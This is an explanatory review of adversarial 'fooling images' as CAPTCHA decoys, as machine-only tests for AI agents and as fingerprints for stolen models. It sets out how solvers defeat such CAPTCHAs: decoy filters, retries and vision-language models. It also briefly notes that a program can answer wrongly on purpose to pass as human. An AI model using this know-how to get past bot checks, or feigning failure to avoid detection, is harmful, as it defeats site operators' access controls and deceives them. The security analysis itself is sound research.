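The instruction has to name an object, and the name may lead people to choose the decoys. Zhou and Firestone point out that labels and context are known to help people identify objects, especially in ambiguous or degraded pictures. A decoy for "theater curtain" might be a pattern of red vertical stripes that means nothing without a label but could look like folds of cloth to someone searching for curtains.

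A visitor who sees an obvious photograph of a curtain can select it and ignore the stripes. But a cautious visitor told to select "all" matching pictures may include doubtful ones. Reddy and Cheng quote a respondent who never knew whether a square with only a small piece of a traffic light counted.

The word "real" in the instruction helps visitors reject fooling images that resemble the object named. A visitor asked for pictures "of theater curtains" might accept red stripes because they look like a curtain. Asking for a "real image" of one gives the visitor a reason to reject the stripes, since they don't appear to be an actual curtain.

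Only the example with fooling images alone includes the word "real" in its instructions. The other two versions ask for "an image of a FLAGPOLE", even though the combined grid also contains fooling images. The version with "real" had the highest success rate, but it was also the only one without patches, so the results don't show how much the word contributed. To find out, Hitaj and colleagues would have had to test the same grids with and without it.

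A designer could also leave out the object's name. DeepCAPTCHA, one of the designs that Xu and colleagues describe, shows a perturbed photograph and asks the visitor to select other pictures of the same kind. A vague resemblance might be less convincing when people compare an image with a sample photograph instead of a word, but participants in Zhou and Firestone's static test saw both sample photographs and the label and still beat chance.

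Testing the decoys on people before using them would be more reliable than either change. Zhou and Firestone suggest making such tests part of the process that produces the images, since they could not predict which ones people would be able to match to a label. For CAPTURE, this would mean showing each candidate decoy in a grid under its own label and discarding it if too many people select it. Each usable decoy would then take more computing on average, because some images would be discarded after a long search to produce them.

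## Would such a CAPTCHA stop today's solvers?

Decoys work only against a solver that labels every picture in the grid. A solver could instead use one classifier to discard anything that doesn't look like a photograph and a second to label the rest. To counter this, Hitaj and colleagues propose perturbing the genuine photographs too, but they did not test this.

### Can perturbed photographs defeat a filter?

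CPPN images have a style that a network can learn. The ImageNet network that Nguyen and colleagues retrained to reject them also rejected 64% of the human-bred CPPN pictures from Picbreeder. A filter built just to detect CPPN images has an easier task, because it only separates two kinds of picture. Its makers can also train it on decoys collected from the website.

Even a mediocre filter would help a solver a great deal. Take a grid with one genuine photograph and two decoys. Suppose the filter removes each decoy with probability f and wrongly removes the photograph with probability w. If all mistakes are independent, then

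pass rate = a × (1 − w) × [1 − t × (1 − f)]²

where a is the solver's accuracy on the photograph and t is the probability that a decoy fools it. The table uses 80% for a and 70% for t, as in the earlier estimates.

| Decoys removed | Genuine photographs removed | Passes on one try |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (no filter) | 0% | 7.2% |
| 64% | 0% | 45% |
| 95% | 5% | 71% |
| 95% | 50% | 37% |
| 95% | 90% | 7.4% |

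The last two rows show that the perturbations would have to make the filter throw out nine in ten genuine photographs to bring the solver back to about 7%.

Perturbing the photographs seems unlikely to fool a filter that the designer has never seen. Perturbations that make an ImageNet classifier confuse a curtain with a hammer do not target the filter's decision about whether a picture is a photograph. The designer would have to build a similar filter, perturb the photographs against it and hope that the effect transfers. A perturbed photograph also keeps the large-scale structure of its scene, which CPPN images lack. The solver's makers can also include perturbed photographs in the filter's training.

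The perturbations could even help a solver. If only the photographs are perturbed, a program that detects perturbations can pick them out without knowing anything about decoys. The detector that Freiberger and colleagues trained on perturbed pictures was 99.01% accurate, although it had to recognize only one kind of attack. The designer would have to perturb the decoys as well to remove this clue.

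Perturbing the photographs could still help by making the second classifier mislabel the curtain. But the protection would then come from the perturbations, and the decoys would add little.

A more promising reply is to search for decoys that fool both a classifier and a filter. Borji did this with altered photographs, and a detector that had previously caught all such photographs caught none of the new ones. But the search relied on knowing the type of detector, which a CAPTCHA designer doesn't know. It may also be hard to make a decoy look more like a photograph to software without making it look more like an object to people. When Fort and Whitaker pushed their searches toward the structure of photographs, they got recognizable scenes.

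### Models that can answer "none of these"

A vision-language model may not need a separate filter, because it isn't limited to a fixed list of labels. It can describe a decoy as an abstract pattern of red stripes and leave it unselected. It can also use the word "real" in the instruction, which an ordinary classifier can't.

A solver that can decline to name an object could plausibly avoid being fooled by CAPTURE's decoys, because they were not designed with such a model in mind. This has not been tested, since Hitaj and colleagues ran the decoys only on six ImageNet classifiers.

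This is less certain for decoys designed with such models in mind. A model that can answer "abstract pattern" may still answer "curtain." CLIP isn't limited to a fixed list of labels either, yet Freiberger and colleagues fooled it with unrecognizable pictures, and similar pictures might fool chat models too. But the solver's makers can choose among many models and need only one that the decoys don't fool. The 70% transfer rate among ImageNet classifiers is weak evidence of how often a decoy would fool all of these models.

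### The solver moves second

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, survey protective uses of adversarial images, including CAPTCHAs. They point out that the protector must settle on an image before releasing it, and the adversary then has unlimited attempts to defeat it. Tests against an opponent that doesn't adapt therefore overstate how well every such method works.

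The imbalance is smaller for a CAPTCHA than for a photograph posted online. A website can replace its challenges, and a solver has only a short time to answer each one. But the solver's makers can save the challenges, study them for as long as they like and improve the solver.

In *Adversarial CAPTCHAs*, Shi, Xu and colleagues (2019) measured how much training on perturbed images helps a solver. They perturbed CAPTCHAs made of four handwritten digits. A network that solved 95.87% of the unperturbed CAPTCHAs solved none of the perturbed ones. After they trained it on digits perturbed with the CAPTCHA designer's methods but on different networks, it solved between 21% and 28%. When the training also included digits perturbed on the designer's own network, it solved between 39% and 49%.

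A solver has to read all four digits correctly, so a success rate of 21% to 28% means it got about 70% of individual digits right. Shi and colleagues still call their CAPTCHAs resilient, because real attackers would have to guess how the designer makes the perturbations. That is a fair point about the higher figures, but even 21% is far above the 1% at which Bursztein and colleagues consider a CAPTCHA broken, and attackers can make several attempts.

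Retries raise the solver's pass rate further. With the weak filter in the table, which removes 64% of decoys, a solver passes 45% of the time on one try and about 95% of the time within five tries.

### What the designer can change

A designer can respond by replacing the decoys often, since a solver can recognize any it has stored. In *A Low-Cost Attack against the hCaptcha System*, Hossen and Hei (2021) collected 48,330 pictures from hCaptcha and found that 9,854 of them belonged to sets of exact copies. The service had made no attempt to alter pictures before reusing them.

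Fresh decoys take a lot of computation. A website that shows 10,000 grids a day with two decoys in each would need 20,000 new decoys a day to avoid repeating any. Gupta and colleagues' longer CPPN search took more than three days to produce 1,000 images against a single network. At that speed, the website would need about 60 such searches running constantly. Searching against five networks, as Hitaj and colleagues did, would take longer still, and the website would also have to test the results on people.

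Changing the method that generates the decoys could defeat a filter trained only on CPPN images. This would work until the solver's makers had collected enough examples of the new style. The designer has few known methods to choose from, since static and gradient-ascent images both stopped working when Hitaj and colleagues resized them. A solver can also use a filter trained on photographs instead of decoys, and a new style alone might not get past it.

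Limiting the number of attempts is easier. Hossen and Hei's results suggest that hCaptcha did little to limit them at the time. They put the service on their own website and had a program try to register 800 accounts, pausing one second between attempts. It created 723 accounts, and hCaptcha blocked only 17 attempts. When they ran 50 copies of the program at once, hCaptcha blocked 24 to 48 of them each time.

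Limiting attempts helps most when the solver seldom passes. A solver that passes 7.2% of the time has a 20% chance of passing at least once in three attempts, while one that passes 45% of the time has an 83% chance. Few people would fail three CAPTURE grids in a row, but a limit per internet address can lock out people who share an address with a bot.

The designer must also decide which mistakes to forgive. When Hossen and Hei selected all the right pictures on hCaptcha and at most one wrong one, the service accepted 73.5% of their answers to single-page challenges. If CAPTURE also forgave one wrong selection, a solver without a filter would fail only when both decoys fooled it, and its pass rate would rise from 7.2% to 41%, assuming the decoys fool it independently. The website could instead forgive a mistake about a photograph but fail anyone who selects a decoy. This rule would hurt only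 visitors who think a decoy resembles the object.

### How well do present solvers do?

Today's solvers pass most ordinary picture CAPTCHAs. In *Robot Visions*, Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026) tested free models that run on an ordinary laptop, and counted a challenge as solved only if every selection was right. CLIP solved 58% of 662 reCAPTCHA challenges that show nine separate photographs. If its mistakes are independent, that corresponds to judging about 94% of individual photographs correctly. An object detector solved 43.5% of 338 challenges that divide one photograph into 16 squares.

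On live websites, the combined solver passed 463 of 500 sessions (92.6%), with up to 20 challenges in each session. Sivakorn and Gottlieb explain that reCAPTCHA accepts some imperfect answers and that the solver can try again. They calculate that a solver that passes 43.5% of single challenges has a 94.3% chance of passing at least one of five, if the attempts are independent. In sessions that contained only grids of nine photographs, the success rate was 99.5%.

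Claude Sonnet 5, a general-purpose AI assistant, did even better on separate photographs. Following only written instructions, it solved 95.5% of 200 challenges with nine photographs and 50.5% of 200 challenges with 16 squares. Most of its mistakes in the latter were on squares at the edge of an object, which people also find ambiguous. In the study by Searles and colleagues, people got about 81% of reCAPTCHA's picture challenges right. The two studies used different challenges and scoring, but their results don't suggest that people are still better at recognizing the photographs.

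Slightly older models did much worse. In *IllusionCAPTCHA*, Ding, Ding and colleagues (2025) gave the chat models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro 30 reCAPTCHA challenges each, without asking for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4o solved 40% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 33%.

Specialized solvers had high success rates much earlier. Sivakorn and Gottlieb cite an attack that solved 70.78% of reCAPTCHA challenges in 2016, and Hossen and Hei's program solved 95.93% of 270 live hCaptcha challenges. But Hossen and Hei first had to train a network on the nine categories that hCaptcha used at the time. The free models that Sivakorn and Gottlieb tested accept any object name without further training, so a designer gains little by adding categories.

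Unusual drawing styles don't seem to be much of an obstacle either. In *Breaking Darknet CAPTCHAs with general purpose LLM* (2026), chat models had to find the insects in grids of pictures drawn in many styles, some heavily distorted. The models mostly recognized the insects and made most of their mistakes when converting positions into cell numbers. One model made no numbering mistakes and missed only two insects in 90 cells, both highly distorted.

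None of these solvers faced decoys, but the results show that CAPTURE can't rely on solvers failing to recognize the genuine photograph. Nearly all of its protection would have to come from the decoys. If a solver would pass 95.5% of grids without decoys, as the assistant did, two independent decoys would each have to fool it 90% of the time to bring its pass rate below 1%.

### Other designs that exploit the gap

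Several other CAPTCHAs depend on differences between human and machine vision, mostly by hiding or disturbing a real object instead of adding decoys.

In the picture version of Shi and colleagues' CAPTCHA, the visitor sees a sample photograph and must find another of the same kind among ten candidates. All the photographs carry perturbations as strong as people will tolerate, rather than as faint as possible. The 125 participants chose correctly 79% to 82% of the time, depending on the strength of the perturbations, compared with 80% for unperturbed photographs. Everyone did the unperturbed ones first, so practice may have hidden a small loss of accuracy. At the same strengths, classifiers mostly got less than 4% right, even after the photographs were blurred or otherwise filtered.

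Shi and colleagues did not test retrained solvers on the picture version, because training on ImageNet takes too much computation. They expected the picture version to be more secure than the text version, where retraining solvers had worked fairly well. Ding and colleagues report that adversarial noise added to images often fails to fool models other than the one it was designed for, and that a newer chat model with better vision can read such images.

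*Defensive Adversarial CAPTCHA* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that generates new pictures instead of altering existing ones. The designer enters a category such as "goldfish", and a language model expands it into a sentence such as "A goldfish swims in the bowl". An image generator then draws the scene in many small steps, and at each step the method adjusts the picture so that three known classifiers will mislabel it. The result is meant to look like a natural photograph, so a filter that rejects odd pictures would probably accept it.

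The pictures fooled classifiers outside the group of three 95.4% to 99.4% of the time, with any wrong label counted as a success. But the published procedure checks the target classifier's answer at every step and stops when it is wrong. A website can't do this with a solver it has never seen, so the figures probably overstate how often the pictures would fool one. Du and colleagues report no pass rate for people and no test on vision-language models. A model that recognizes a goldfish despite the adjustments would defeat the design.

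IllusionCAPTCHA, designed by Ding and colleagues, uses an image generator to blend a word or a familiar object, such as the Eiffel Tower, into a scene such as a forest. People tend to notice the hidden shape, while models tend to describe the forest. The visitor chooses among four answers. One names the hidden content, and the other three describe the visible scene. Two of those three are long because chat models tend to choose long descriptions.

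GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro identified none of the 30 hidden pictures or words and chose the long decoy descriptions every time. Of 23 people, 20 passed on the first attempt and two more on the second. Some who failed had recognized a television character but didn't know its name.

But the multiple-choice format is a weakness. Random guessing succeeds a quarter of the time, and a solver whose makers know the design may not need to find the hidden shape, because it can rule out the three answers that describe the visible scene. Ding and colleagues tested two chat models that did not know the design. Both models also date from 2024 and scored less than half as high on reCAPTCHA as Claude Sonnet 5 did on grids of nine photographs, so the 0% result is weak evidence about current models.

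Mooney images reduce a photograph to pure black and white, which removes texture and many edges. According to *MooneyMaker* (2026), people often can't recognize them at first and have to use prior knowledge and combine information from large areas of the picture. The paper names CAPTCHAs as one application. *VIPER Strike* (2026), a paper on defeating CAPTCHAs that require visual reasoning, cites a 2025 design of this kind, Mi-captcha.

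People would pass a Mooney CAPTCHA by finding an object that is hard to see, whereas they pass CAPTURE by rejecting pictures in which they see nothing. Naming the object in the instruction would probably help them, and it would help a vision-language model too. Li and colleagues' best models matched or beat people on heavily distorted photographs, so it is doubtful that people still have a large advantage here.

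*Perceptual Gaps* (2026) proposes writing words in ASCII art, where each large letter is made of many small characters. The hypothesis is that people easily see the overall shape while models struggle with the unusual symbols.

The table compares the designs whose pass rates have been measured or estimated. The solver figures for CAPTURE are the earlier estimates for a solver without a filter. The solver figures for the design by Du and colleagues are the share of individual pictures that a classifier labeled correctly.

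| Design | People | Solvers | Kind of solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTURE with fooling images | 96.5% | 7% to 24% | ImageNet classifiers |
| Perturbed photographs (Shi and colleagues) | 79% to 82% | mostly below 4% | ImageNet classifiers |
| Generated pictures (Du and colleagues) | not measured | 0.6% to 4.6% | ImageNet classifiers |
| Hidden pictures (Ding and colleagues) | 87% on the first try | 0% | two chat models from 2024 |

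CAPTURE has the best result with people and the weakest with machines. Its high human pass rate is an advantage, because designs that hide or disturb an object can also make it harder for people to recognize. But the machine figures come from solvers that were not specially adapted to the design, and they are the most likely to change.

In their survey, Zhang and colleagues find the same weakness in other adversarial CAPTCHAs. They rate 16 and class only five as tested against solvers or countermeasures adapted to them. CAPTURE is among the other 11. Only two of the 16, IllusionCAPTCHA and a set of reasoning puzzles called Next-Gen CAPTCHAs, were tested against multimodal chat models. The researchers find no evidence from sustained operation for any of the 16.

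Zhang and colleagues recommend no longer promising complete prevention and instead measuring how much a protection costs the attacker. CAPTURE would probably do poorly by that measure if a simple filter works. The solver's makers would have to train the filter once and run it on nine small pictures per grid, while the website would have to keep finding new decoys and testing them on people.

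## Can fooling images serve to identify a machine?

Fooling images could keep people out of a website, though they may do little to keep out current programs. The site could show a visitor pictures of static and ask for the label of each. A program with the right classifier could answer, but a person would have to guess.

This test needs images that transfer to every machine the website wants to admit and give people no clue to the label, even when the website offers a list to choose from. These requirements conflict, because the images that are least readable to people tend to work on only one network. CPPN images transfer better, but people can often match them to a label.

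How well the test separates programs from people depends heavily on the list of labels offered. Suppose the website shows 20 CPPN images and admits anyone who gets at least 11 right. If each image independently fools the visitor's network 70% of the time, the average rate that Hitaj and colleagues found, the program passes 95% of the time. A person choosing among four unrelated labels gets about half of the images right and would pass 41% of the time. With 48 labels, people get about 10% right and would pass less than once in a million attempts.

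Without a list, programs would also have trouble. A chat model might describe static as static, which is accurate but would be marked wrong. To pass, it would have to run an image classifier that uses the website's labels, so the test would admit programs with that kind of classifier, not AI systems in general.

### Humans Not Invited

An art project from 2018 came close to this idea. Vice's *'Humans Not Invited' Is a CAPTCHA Test That Welcomes Bots* describes a website by the internet artist Damjanski that showed visitors a grid of blurry blue and gray squares and asked them to select, for example, all the squares with selfie sticks. Anyone who failed was told that they were human and not invited.

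Damjanski told Vice that the squares were real photographs blurred by an algorithm. They were therefore not fooling images, and each had a correct answer that came from the original picture. The artist also said a specially written program could find the right squares from a handful of pixels. That suggests a program could pass by matching pixel values, without recognizing a selfie stick.

More than 30 bots got in, and the website published their internet addresses. But some Reddit users said they had passed by hand, and two readers commenting on Sophos's account of the project claimed to have passed on their second and third attempts. No one at Vice's technology site passed. Nobody counted how many people tried, so the successes may have been lucky guesses. On the project's Product Hunt page, another user reported getting in with faked web requests, which would not require looking at the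 pictures.

### A person with a classifier

Even perfect images could not rule out that a person is involved, because a person can save the pictures, run a classifier on them and type in the labels. Passing shows only that the visitor has access to a suitable model.

A short time limit would stop someone who copies the answers by hand, but not someone who has a program take the whole test and then uses the account themselves. The website would have to keep checking after admission, and even then a person could tell the program what to write.

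The reversed test can't reliably catch programs either. PetaPixel's *This AI-Generated Optical Illusion Test Could Replace CAPTCHAs* (2025) reports a researcher's prediction that CAPTCHAs may eventually need tasks that AI can do and people cannot. Solving such a task would identify a visitor as a machine. But a program built to pass as a person can answer wrongly on purpose, so the test works only on programs not designed to evade it.

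### Tests for AI agents

Interest in tests that admit only machines has grown with AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on their own. A search found several such tests from 2025 and 2026, but none uses images.

Most tests for identifying machines rely on speed or computation. Engel's *Clawptcha* requires a reaction within 100 milliseconds, a click at exactly five seconds, or a quick calculation. imrobot's *I'm a robot* requires a chain of text operations, such as reversing a string and re-encoding it. BOTCHA, a guestbook for agents, describes data operations in words, mixes in instructions that the agent should ignore, and allows 30 seconds. Moltbook, a social network for agents, may require an agent to solve a math problem before posting, according to a copy of its instructions on skills.cat.

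The company Browser Use tested for machines with scrambled word problems. In one example from Secilmis's *Prove You Are a Robot*, a bird flies between two approaching trains. The text has random capitals and symbols throughout, and the numbers are written in Toki Pona, an invented language. The company retired the test in August 2026. It now advises most users to create an access key and give it to their agent, so a person vouches for the program.

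In *ACAPTCHA*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed five earlier tests of this kind and objected that a ten-line script could pass any of them. They designed their own test to exclude both people and simple scripts. The visitor reads three linked technical reports and answers a question about each within 15 seconds. Later questions depend on earlier reports, so a program must also remember what it has read.

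The researchers tried the test on Claude Code, an AI programming agent, which took a median of 7.1 seconds per round. They report that it passed 18 of 20 sessions (90%), but this counts only whether the answers came in time. A session has three rounds and stops after a failed one, and the 20 sessions produced 47 rounds instead of 60. At least seven sessions therefore ended early, which leaves at most 13 full passes. No people took the test, but the researchers calculated from typical reading and typing speeds that a person would need at least 148 seconds per round.

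Xu, Li and colleagues accept that they can't exclude a person whose tools meet all the requirements in time. They mention a possible future visual version, with questions about dense technical diagrams that people could read, but not quickly enough. The time limit would be hard to set because less is known about how fast people read diagrams than about how fast they read text.

The advantage of fooling images over all these tests is that they wouldn't need a strict time limit, because extra time wouldn't help a person work out the label of an image that looks like static. A person can eventually solve a word problem, so the website has to set a strict limit, which can also shut out slow agents. But a person could still pass a fooling-image test by using a suitable classifier, and an agent without one would fail.

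### Identifying one particular model

Poor transfer is a problem for a test that should admit many machines, but it is useful for identifying one. If only the model that an image was made for gives the expected label, the image works as a fingerprint. The owner of a classifier could use such images to find out whether an online service is running a stolen copy. The check needs only the service's answers:

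1. Choose labels at random, and for each one use gradient steps to turn random noise into an image that the owner's model gives that label.
2. Store the images and labels in secret.
3. Send the images to the suspect model and record its labels.
4. Count how many match the stored labels, and compare the count with what unrelated models would produce.

Suppose an unrelated model gives the stored label 20% of the time, independently for each image. The probability that it matches all ten images is

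0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000001

or about one in ten million. The result depends heavily on the transfer rate. At 47%, ten matches out of ten would occur about once in 1,900 tries, and at 68% about once in 47. Independence is also a generous assumption, since a network that happens to resemble the owner's may match many of the images at once.

These images don't have to be unrecognizable to people, because the test doesn't involve people. Starting from noise is still convenient, since the owner needs no photographs and doesn't have to retrain the model.

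### Does the fingerprint survive changes to the model?

A copy is rarely identical to the original. Someone who runs a classifier on a small device may remove many of its internal weights (pruning) or store them with fewer digits (quantization). Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Intrinsic Examples*, tested whether the labels stay the same after these changes. They wanted to check that a device still runs a client's model properly, not to detect stolen models.

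One test used 200 fooling images made for a CIFAR-10 network that labeled 80.5% of test photographs correctly. After pruning removed 80% of its weights, the network still gave the stored label to 98% of the images. At 95% pruning, the figure fell to 64%, although accuracy on photographs had dropped by only 0.8 percentage points. A second set of images was made while small random changes were added to the weights at every step, so that each image had to work on slightly different versions of the network. All of these images kept their labels at 95% pruning. By comparison, at most 42.5% of perturbed photographs kept their labels at 80% pruning.

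Wang and colleagues found that about ten images give a reliable score. With fewer, the result varied too much from one set to another.

The more robust images were worse at revealing tampering. The researchers altered a few weights so that the network mislabeled one chosen picture but otherwise worked almost as before. The score of the plain images fell to 88%, while images made to withstand the worst small changes to the weights stayed at 100%. An image that survives such changes helps an owner identify a stolen copy but does not alert a client to sabotage.

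### Does an unrelated model give the same labels?

A fingerprint is useful only if it survives changes to its network and unrelated networks don't match it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021) measured both properties in *Characteristic Examples*. They made 100 images from noise for VGG-16 and ran them on pruned copies of it and on VGG-19, its closest relative. VGG-19 gave the stored label to 47% of the plain images.

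To reduce this, the researchers removed the broadest patterns from each image at every step. A standard transform splits an image into waves of different widths, and they deleted about 200 of the 50,176 waves in each color channel, or 0.4%. Classifiers depend strongly on these broad patterns, so the researchers expected them to account for much of the transfer. After the patterns were removed, VGG-19 gave the stored label to only 16% of the images. The table shows what share of the images got the stored label.

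| How the images were made | VGG-19 | VGG-16, 40% of weights removed | VGG-16, 80% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 47% | 60% | 25% |
| Slight changes to weights | 60% | 90% | 60% |
| Broad patterns removed | 16% | 69% | 29% |
| Broad patterns removed, slight changes to weights | 24% | 89% | 56% |
| Broad patterns removed, larger changes to weights | 98% | 100% | 100% |

The plain images would identify the wrong network, since VGG-19 matched more of them than the heavily pruned copy. Making the images work under larger changes to the weights had the opposite problem, because an image that works on a wide range of altered networks also works on VGG-19.

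The fourth row is the best compromise, but an owner could no longer require all ten images to match. Again assuming independence, if the owner accepts seven or more matches, a copy that matches on 89% of images passes 98% of checks, while a network that matches on 24% passes about 0.3%. Using more images would separate the two further.

Wang and colleagues also compared five pruned copies with seven other networks. With the broad patterns removed and the weights varied, each copy matched more images than any of the other networks. This was true even in the last row, where VGG-19 matched 98% of the images and the copies matched 100%. A threshold between those two figures would be too fragile to support an accusation of copying, even though it would separate all 12 models correctly.

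Networks of the same design are a harder test. On CIFAR-10, 20 networks that differed from the original only in their random starting weights matched an average of 68% of the plain images. Removing broad patterns from the images lowered this to 28%, while guessing among the ten labels would match 10%. An innocent company's network could therefore match several images if the company trained a standard design on the same public data.

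### Other fingerprints

Many other methods start from photographs. *IPGuard* (2021) uses points close to the boundary between two labels, where networks differ most. A thief can also train a new network on the original's answers, which copies its behavior but not its weights. The best fingerprint therefore transfers to such copies but not to independently trained networks. *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples* (Lukas et al., 2021) looks for perturbed images with this property. It reports an AUC of 100% for distinguishing copies from independently trained networks, compared with 63% for earlier fingerprints.

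Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection*, calculate how strong the perturbation should be. They take a photograph that the owner's model labels correctly with a large lead, find the smallest change δ that switches the label, and multiply it by a factor τ greater than 1. The factor must satisfy

1 + 2ε / (c‖δ‖) < τ < m / (2L‖δ‖)

The lower limit on τ protects against changes to a stolen copy. Near the boundary, the new label's lead grows at a rate c, so going past the boundary by (τ − 1)‖δ‖ gives a lead of about c(τ − 1)‖δ‖. Tampering that shifts each raw score by up to ε can reduce this lead by up to 2ε, so the lead must be larger than 2ε. The upper limit protects innocent models. They give the correct label a lead of at least m, and the perturbation can reduce it by at most 2Lτ‖δ‖, where L limits how fast their scores change, so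 this reduction must be less than m. For example, if ‖δ‖ = 1, ε = 0.5, c = 2, m = 8 and L = 1, τ must lie between 1.5 and 4.

The upper limit shows the advantage of a photograph over static. An unrelated model is likely to give the photograph its correct label, and so unlikely to give the stored one. Static has no correct label, so nothing similar makes the stored label unlikely. In practice, Yang and colleagues estimate ε, m and L from a sample of models and ignore the most extreme values, so the limits are not guaranteed to hold. They report that the method consistently outperforms earlier ones based on perturbed images.

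Fingerprinting has also spread to models that produce text. According to *SIF* (2026), optimized images can make a vision-language model give distinctive answers, but a thief can alter the model so that it no longer gives them. The thief could also make the model reject odd-looking images, which would be easier with static than with slightly altered photographs. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026), which studies language models without using images, argues against relying on a few isolated questions and answers. It trains the model to carry a signature spread over many responses, and reports recovering that signature from three models after every modification tested.

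The owner may be dishonest too. *FIT-Print* (2025) reports that existing fingerprints are generally open to false claims, in which someone prepares a fingerprint that also matches other people's models. It proposes fixing a target signature in advance and adjusting the test images until the model's output matches it, which makes such claims harder. With fooling images, a false accuser could search for images that fool many networks at once, as Nguyen and colleagues did with three. Ten matches out of ten would then prove nothing, because the one-in-ten-million figure assumes that unrelated models rarely give the stored label. A court or other neutral party would have to run the same images on independently trained models before accepting the match as evidence.
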